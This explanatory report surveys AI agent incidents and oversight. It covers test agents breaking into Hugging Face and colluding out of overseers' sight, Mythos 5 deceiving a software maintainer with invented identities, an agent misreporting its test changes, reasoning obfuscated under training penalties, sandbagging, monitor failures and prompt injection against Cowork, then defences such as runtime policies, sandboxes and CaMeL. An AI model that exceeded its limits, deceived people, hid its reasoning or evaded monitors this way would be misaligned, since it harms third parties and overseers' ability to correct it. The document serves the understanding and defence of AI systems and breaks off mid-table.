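In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 10% found out only later. It was often too late to undo all of the harm, since 40% of the reports that covered recovery described a permanent loss, either total (23%) or partial (17%), such as work the user hadn't yet saved to version control.

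The study concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a tool call will do to the files. In many of these cases, then, users and agents lacked a way to see or undo a command's effects, and asking the agent to be careful would not have provided one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

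The task came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to exploit it to obtain hidden text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. They worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, though they could fetch software from an internal package store. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

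Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these began searching their surroundings for another way to pass. They found they could leave messages for one another in the package store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

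Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the task. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so any of the agents could have passed by handing in the flag it already had.

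OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues classified 100 agents that joined in the peak hour and found that roughly 60% were mainly looking for the scorer and 30% mainly for solutions or records of other attempts. They didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they think the two motives often overlapped.

The agents used login credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. They also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on a third company's service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected, but on 19 July agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

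#### What the agents wrote about it

The agents recognised that the attack was not part of their job. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined the attack.

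A few agents did hold back. One called the attack malicious and did not join it. Another decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen access. A third considered emailing a real researcher to ask for a private dataset. It first asked for consent on the message board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

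That veto shows that the agents had come to look to one another for permission. They knew the limits their users had set, but treated other agents' approval as enough to override them. None of them alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six considered it, and the agents' reasons for not doing so included that reporting wasn't their task and that there was no user to tell.

Some agents also deliberately risked their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, and described this as altruistic. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread from there to channels it had never approved, so the behaviour may not show that the agents had values of their own.

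#### Which checks were missing

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents in training runs had been leaving one another messages since May, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and staff decided not to stop the run. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weakness it had found, but the people in charge of incident response had not understood how significant the messages were. The tests restarted on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

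Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. So agents meant to have no internet access had been using the internet for well over a week before anyone stopped them.

OpenAI has since tested the safeguards it had left off. Its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they used the standard harness and instructions from OpenAI's coding product. These are the company's own preliminary results, and the agents were not trying to get past those particular safeguards.

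The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, in what appear to have been small tests.

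### An attack the model would have called harmful

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it disabled the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

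AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

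Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July. A general security monitor detected unusual traffic on the 28th, and staff shut everything down within an hour. Some runs also had faulty instructions, from which the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. As at OpenAI, a seemingly impossible task may have pushed agents towards cheating. But Mythos 5 also attacked in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

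Mythos 5 may have believed that none of this was real, since the network was simulated and the people could have been too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by rebuilding the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

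An honest mistake about the facts therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model's reasoning may be biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports this explanation. It covers four other break-ins by Claude models during tests, in which the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. But the direct question and the attack also gave Mythos 5 different contexts, so it may have no settled belief that carries over from one to the other. Either way, a model's correct answer to a question about right and wrong is poor evidence of what it will do during a task.

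Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### How common is this?

Collections of incidents can't show how often agents cause harm. That rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the number of all runs, and a collection contains only some of the harmful ones. It leaves out harm that nobody noticed, as well as the runs in which an agent did its task correctly, because nobody reports those.

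The proportions within a collection can also mislead. Of the file reports, 40% described permanent loss, but this may well overstate the usual share, because people who lose their files for good have more reason to complain in public than people who restore them in a minute.

The reports also vary in quality. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) studies public accounts of coding agents that went beyond their users' control, and one researcher classified them all. In one case, a schedule capped at 17 runs launched 116, but the only evidence is the user's own reading of the logs. Two of the reports were drafted with AI help, and an agent wrote a third. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which lists 487 events disclosed since 2022, at least separates actual harm from demonstrations. It counts the Replit deletion as actual harm, but not a 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make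 Microsoft's Copilot leak data, because no one documented harm to a customer.

Tests do have a known number of runs, but the rates they give are wildly different:

| What was searched | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |
| All of AISI's runs | 10 of 122 runs | about 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search, of hacking tests with possible internet access | 3 incidents in about 141,000 transcripts | about 1 in 47,000 |
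| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | about 1 in 120 million |

The top row describes one model on one hard task, with its filters off and the internet open. The bottom row includes a vast number of transcripts in which the agent had no chance of reaching a real system. Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts in which the agent did have internet access, and the fourth incident was in that batch. Its wider search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged. None of these figures measures the risk for a company that connects an agent to its customer database. AISI's figures come closest to showing what a capable model may do when a task is hard and nothing outside the model restrains it.

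Both the collections and the searches would miss some failures, because nothing visibly breaks. Suppose training left a model with objections to a task, and instead of refusing, it accepted the work and did it badly. The user would see only a poor result and couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability to do better. To find out, a tester would have to compare the model's work on many equally hard tasks, including some it had reason to object to and some it didn't.

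## Can overseers tell what an agent is deciding, and why?

Overseers can usually find out what an agent did, and often what it is about to do, but its reasons are much harder to establish. The evidence comes from the agent's action log, its chain of thought and measurements inside the network. Each can mislead, and when harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

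### What an overseer can look at

For the quarterly sales report, the action log would show that the agent queried the billing table, built a spreadsheet and emailed it to four people. The log is the best evidence of what happened, and may later be legal evidence, provided the harness stores it where the agent can't alter it. But it gives little evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the entries would look the same whether the agent misread the staff directory or knew that one of the four shouldn't have the file.

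The chain of thought can show a plan before it takes effect, and it sometimes contains facts that the agent leaves out of its report to the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent asked to update a set of tests failed to convert one and deleted it, writing in its reasoning, "There's one test that I removed". It then told the user that the tests had been converted. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions.

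Researchers can take measurements inside the network by recording its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They can then look for patterns that accompany a topic or a kind of behaviour. This requires direct access to the model, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't do it.

Such a company may not see the full chain of thought either, because some providers release only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can omit hesitations and changes of mind that a monitor would need to see, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

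### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. It is monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict misconduct better than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends partly on who is reading, since an expert may spot a problem that a weaker monitor misses.

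Suppose the sales agent writes, "I'll send this to NR-7, because that is the northern region's list." The reasoning is faithful, because that is why the agent chose the list. But NR-7 includes an outside consultant, and the monitor has no way to detect this, so it lets the email through.

Suppose the agent decides to attach customer accounts because last quarter's report, which is in its context, had an attachment. But it writes, "The regional heads need the customer accounts to understand the drop, so I'll attach them." This reasoning is unfaithful because the stated reason is false. It is still monitorable, because the monitor can see that the agent is about to send out customer accounts and can raise an alarm.

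Li and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment on deference to authority. They gave an open model, DeepSeek-14B, 398 multiple-choice questions, and in one version of each they claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The model correctly chose pilgrimage in a question about a speech by Pope Urban II, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the question said a "Stanford professor" favoured that answer. It gave the endorsed wrong answer 112 times, including on 48 questions that it had answered correctly without the hint.

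A monitor built on GPT-5.4 then sorted 22 cases into swayed and unswayed answers without a mistake. Its input included the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. But a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right, because every swayed answer was the one the supposed expert had endorsed. The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful, or even useful.

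In 73% of the cases that Li and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning mentioned the expert, but that doesn't establish how much the expert's opinion influenced the answer. To find where in the network the hint took effect, they copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and checked whether the model moved back towards the correct answer. One of the seven versions of this test looked promising at first, but stronger tests did not confirm the effect. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

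### What measurements inside the network can read

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. A developer might record an agent's activations in many cases where it plans to deceive and many where it works honestly, then train a probe to tell the two apart. Running a trained probe on every step takes little compute.

Li and colleagues tested probes on a security task in which DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for flaws. They fed the model's written analysis back into it and recorded its activations. The probes used these activations to detect whether the analysis contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability or tracing where data went. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

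A classifier that saw only the written text did about as well as the probes. The model was reading its own analysis, so its activations would carry information about the words whether or not it had used the steps in that analysis to reach its answer. The probes also had no greater advantage on the model's own analyses than on ones written by another model.

To test whether the pattern affected the model's analyses, Li and colleagues suppressed it while the model wrote new ones. They replaced the part of the activations that the vulnerability probe relied on with its average value, and did the same to five random patterns for comparison.

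| What they suppressed | Verdicts that changed, out of 59 |
|---|---|
| The pattern for identifying a vulnerability | 15 |
| A random pattern | 5 to 11, depending on the pattern |

Suppressing the vulnerability pattern also removed the identification step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. This is better evidence than the probe scores, since it shows that changing the pattern can change the answer. The evidence is still modest because a difference in verdicts this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

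The internal evidence suggested that the written step had some influence on the answer, but monitors judged the analyses poorly. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and had them vote on whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The panel matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while always voting "correct" would have matched 53%. Of the 34 incorrect analyses written by three models, the panel labelled only 4 as incorrect.

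In one case, DeepSeek-14B produced a coherent but incorrect explanation of how a hidden end-of-text marker inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same marker, so the marker does not cause a shortage. The panel accepted the explanation unanimously, but two human experts rejected it. The panel had all the information it needed but lacked the skill to use it, so more faithful reasoning would not have helped. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors.

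Probes can also detect states that an agent doesn't describe. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a pattern that researchers had labelled "desperation" grew stronger before the model cheated on a task and weakened once the cheating had worked. An overseer could use such a signal as a warning. But the label is the researchers' interpretation of what the pattern accompanies, and it doesn't explain why the model cheated. A probe also detects only what its developers had examples of, so it may miss misconduct that nobody anticipated.

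### When training penalises the reasoning

If an agent's reasoning shows that it plans to cheat, the obvious response is to penalise that reasoning during training. Google did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's chain of thought. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task.

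Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any product. During the run, the model's reasoning became 61% less likely to use terms associated with shortcuts, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring those terms. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

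Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise reflects the true number. Then:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall was mostly a change in vocabulary. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

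Training can produce this result without any intention to hide on the model's part. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more likely. Take a hard task where passing earns 1 point, and the grader deducts half a point if it sees a shortcut in the reasoning. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The average scores are then:

- 0.3 for an honest attempt
- 0.5 for a shortcut that the model mentions
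- 1 for a shortcut that it doesn't mention

If training penalizes shortcuts that an agent discloses in its reasoning, some attempts will by chance take the shortcut without mentioning it. Those attempts score highest, so training makes the omission more common. A heavier penalty would make disclosed shortcuts score worse than honest work, but unmentioned ones would still score best. Only a grader that can detect the shortcut in the solution itself removes that advantage.

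Even a penalty applied only to a model's final output may make its reasoning less informative. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments with such penalties in simple environments. When a model was penalised for admitting to a certain kind of cheating in its output, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even when that information was relevant to the task.

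### How much the reasoning still reveals

In July 2025, researchers from most of the leading laboratories and several safety organisations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). The paper calls reading models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and argues that it is imperfect but worth preserving.

The evidence at the time was fairly encouraging for difficult tasks. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has to write it where a monitor can read it. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which Gemini models had to answer a hard question in one science while making their reasoning appear to be about another. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled the monitor.

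Monitoring a model's written reasoning offers less protection against misconduct that takes little thought, and more capable models can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 found that this protection had declined markedly. One test measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, a skill that would also help them disguise it. On chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra had information that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote disproportionately less while misbehaving.

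OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability. It says it did not train directly on the reasoning and did not find that changes to the model's architecture were responsible. If greater capability is the cause, the problem will probably grow with each generation. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has the problem too, and Cheng notes that it scores even higher on the same kind of test. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

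Astra's reasoning is still useful to overseers. When OpenAI had Astra solve hidden mathematics problems alongside its main task, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. Monitors that saw both also remained reliable in most tests where Astra evaded a monitor that saw only its reasoning. With earlier models, OpenAI found that asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor its reasoning about them can also help.

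Misbehavior is hardest to catch when the action looks ordinary and only the agent's reasoning would reveal the problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Deliberately poor work is one example. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming, and its monitors mostly missed the model doing so on safety research.

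### When an agent recognises a test

Developers mostly learn how an agent behaves by testing it, which works only if it behaves the same way in real use. Models now sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or that someone is probably evaluating them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this awareness as a question of external validity, meaning whether test results hold outside the test.

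A small calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Imagine an agent that misbehaves in 0.1% of the situations it takes for tests and 5% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

In real use, where the agent has no reason to suspect a test, the rate is 5%, more than eight times the 0.59% measured in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.59% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

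A model may also behave worse when it concludes that nothing is at stake than when it takes the situation as real, so a bad test result can overestimate or underestimate the real danger. Researchers studying Gemini found that it sometimes took undesired actions after reasoning that its environment was contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more frequent. Claude Mythos 5 likewise often treated the real people it attacked as part of a simulation.

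Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. That limit becomes less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. More realistic tests help, as does monitoring the agent in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and auditors who try to provoke misconduct.

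### Why most alarms are false

Watching real use brings a different problem, which is that most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions.
- It also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 200.

That makes about 209 alarms, of which 9 are real. The chance that any given alarm is real is

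$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4\%$$

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, finding those nine actions takes more than 17 hours. If the harness blocks every flagged action automatically, it stops about 22 harmless actions for each harmful one.

The result depends much more on how common harm is, and on how often the monitor flags harmless actions, than on the share of harmful actions it catches:

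| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Share caught | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 209 | 9 (4%) |
| 10 | 99% | 2% | 210 | 10 (5%) |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| 200 | 90% | 2% | 376 | 180 (48%) |

The bottom row has the 2% rate at which Zhang found severe cases of each behaviour, but that is a rate per session, and a session contains many actions. A monitor will look far better when tested where misconduct is common than where it is rare.

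OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which an AI auditor caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs. But the auditor also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of its alarms were real. That share would fall if misconduct were rarer and the error rates stayed the same.

Subtle misconduct is harder to detect. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested whether auditors could find 33 ways researchers had sabotaged records of AI safety research. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 audited each record twice, and each model at least partly identified 17 of the 33. Three to six human auditors also reviewed each record, and their pooled findings were no better. According to the study, the auditors would not distinguish sabotaged records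 from honest ones well enough in settings where sabotage is rarer.

A second monitor can make the alarms manageable. If it has the same error rates as the first and reviews the 209 alarms, it keeps about 8 of the 9 real ones and only 4 of the 200 false ones. A person then has 12 alarms to read instead of 209, but one more harmful action goes undetected. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic for two language models. A second monitor that uses different evidence, such as activations instead of text, is more likely to make different mistakes.

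### How laboratories monitor their own agents

OpenAI's internal system has layers of this kind. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes at the bottom, then a model that reviews agents' activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, with people to respond to what these find. In 2025 Anthropic said it automatically reviewed its staff's use of Claude Code after the fact, checked proposed changes to the company's code, and ran ordinary security monitoring.

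An accurate alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

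Laboratories have so much material to review that they have little choice but to use AI for most of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and by the end needed a rate limit of 400 million tokens a minute.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes several new vulnerabilities that outside testers found in these systems in three weeks.

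*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in an economic model that when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden. Rare, random audits can deter every type of agent in the model, but only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditors will check. If an agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or make misconduct less rewarding, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping.

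Rein thinks current agents are still relatively bad at hiding what they have done, and points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and the agents' reasoning. He advises developers to prepare for agents that hide their actions better. They should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it because those systems are critical to security.

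## Can rules outside the model limit what an agent does?

Rules outside the model can limit an agent even when nobody can tell why it acts as it does. If a company's email server blocks messages to outside addresses, the agent can't use it to email a quarterly report to an outsider, whether the agent is careless, deceived or deliberately evading its limits. But a rule covers only what the people who wrote it anticipated, and a rule strict enough to stop every harmful action usually stops useful ones too.

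### When each step is fine but the sequence isn't

The sales agent needs to read the customer database and send email, so the manager permits both. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent with both can read customer accounts and email them to anyone. A check that considers one step at a time would allow both steps.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose runtime policies that take the earlier steps into account. A runtime policy is a rule, enforced outside the model, that judges each proposed action before it runs. In their framework it has four inputs:

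- $A$, the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner
- $P_i$, the agent's path so far, meaning the steps it has completed with their inputs and outputs
- $s^*$, the action it proposes to take next
- $\Sigma$, a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents

The output, $\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)$, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the action would violate policy $j$. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can recompute any decision later. A program called the policy engine then combines the outputs into a score for the step, the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

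$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Suppose staff have labelled the company's data from 0 (public) to 5 (most sensitive). The agent has read customer accounts labelled 3, and it now proposes to email an outside consultant. One policy guards against leaks by dividing the highest label the agent has read by the top of the scale, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. Another guards against runaway jobs with a score that rises with the number of steps. The agent has taken 20 steps out of a maximum of 200, so that policy gives 0.1. The total is

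$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.1) = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.64$$

The same tool call gets a different score after a different path, or with a different recipient:

| Highest label read so far | Recipient | Leak policy | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outside consultant | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Colleague | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Outside consultant | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 5 | Outside consultant | 1 | 1.00 |

Ordinary access control is a special case of this framework. It gives 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it doesn't, whatever the path. An agent would therefore score 0 in all four rows if it had permission to send email, and 1 in all four if it didn't.

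An instruction in the prompt makes a violation less likely but can't block one, so it isn't a policy in this sense. Replit's agent could delete a database during a code freeze because the freeze was only an instruction.

The shared record matters when no single agent's path contains the violation. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents may stay within their own permissions, yet information has crossed between the two sides. A policy can catch this only if the engine has recorded what each agent has read.

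### What to do with a score of 0.64

The company has to decide what happens at each score. It might allow actions that score below 0.3 and block those above 0.8. Blocking is the safest response, but in Kaptein and colleagues' scheme it also ends the task, so the manager gets no report. Between the two thresholds, the engine can redirect the agent by adding a hint to its context, such as "send this to internal addresses only", and then score the agent's next proposal. It can also pause and ask a person, which helps only if that person judges the request well.

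Redirecting the agent to change the email would not lower the score in this example, because the leak policy scores what the agent has read, not what the email contains. The score would stay at 0.64 if the agent removed the customer accounts from the email, or even if the email only invited the consultant to lunch.

A policy engine that blocked everything would prevent every violation but make the agents useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore frame the problem as getting as much useful work as possible from all the agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a "risk budget". They also say that if the policy engine fails, agents should stop by default wherever regulation requires the control.

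The formula for the step score treats violations of different policies as independent. With two policies, this hardly matters. The formula gives 0.64, while the right total would be 0.6 if the runaway policy were violated only when the leak policy was too, or 0.7 if the two were never violated together. The error can be much larger with many policies. Twenty policies that each give 0.05 also produce a total of 0.64, but if all twenty covered the same violation, the true probability would be 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

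The 0.6 comes from dividing two labels, so it isn't a measured probability either. Nobody has shown that 60% of such emails are leaks. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment. Two of them belong to Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a policy engine. Kyvvu treats the scores as indicators of severity because it lacks the data to calibrate them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new policy without enforcement at first and checking what it would have blocked.

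### Sandboxes and least privilege

Simpler limits restrict what the agent can reach, regardless of the path it took. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. With read-only access to two tables, the sales agent can't delete a record or look up salaries, whatever it has read before.

A sandbox applies the same idea to the computer the agent runs on. Anthropic describes two boundaries in Claude Code's sandbox. Filesystem isolation keeps the agent to certain folders, so it can't alter system files. Network isolation lets it connect only to approved servers, so it can't send data elsewhere. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

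Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company adapts these boundaries to different users. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often judge whether a command is safe. Its sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, but blocks the network by default. The sandbox reduced requests for permission by 84%. Claude Cowork is for office workers who may not understand the commands, so its code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, where code running inside can't steal them.

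Outsiders demonstrated a way around Cowork's network limits. The virtual machine had to connect to Anthropic's servers because the product doesn't work without them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter let the upload through because it was going to an approved address. Anthropic then changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own credentials.

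Approving a server means approving everything an agent can do through it, as OpenAI found when its test agents used a package store as a message board.

Anthropic found that the isolation technology it had adopted was reliable and that its own additions were the weak point. For instance, early versions of Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so an attacker's settings file could run commands before the user agreed. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators had to collect its logs afterwards.

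### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's choices

The attack on Cowork was a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A customer of the sales company could try one by writing "also send this file to the following address" in the notes on their own account. The model receives the manager's request and the customer's note as text in the same context, and nothing reliably marks which is an instruction and which is data.

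Developers can train models to resist such instructions, and this works well against simple attempts. Anthropic reports that on one test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Filters that look for suspicious text have a similar weakness and can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks to test defences, tried a filter called PIGuard on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, but 8.2% of AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

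CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the quarterly report, it would go like this:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the company's data. It writes a short program that queries the tables, summarises the results and emails the summary to the regional heads.
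2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program.
3. Where the program needs someone to make sense of the customer notes, a separate "quarantined" model reads them. This model has no tools, so a hidden instruction might distort its summary but can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call it can check a policy, such as one against emailing private data to people who have no right to see it.

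The customer's note can't add a recipient, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the note. But the agent also can't respond to anything the program didn't allow for. If the two tables conflict and the program has no step for that, the agent can't check a third.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with 13 defences outside the model, using several sets of simulated tasks. This table gives results for CaMeL, RATION and a tool filter that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

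| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
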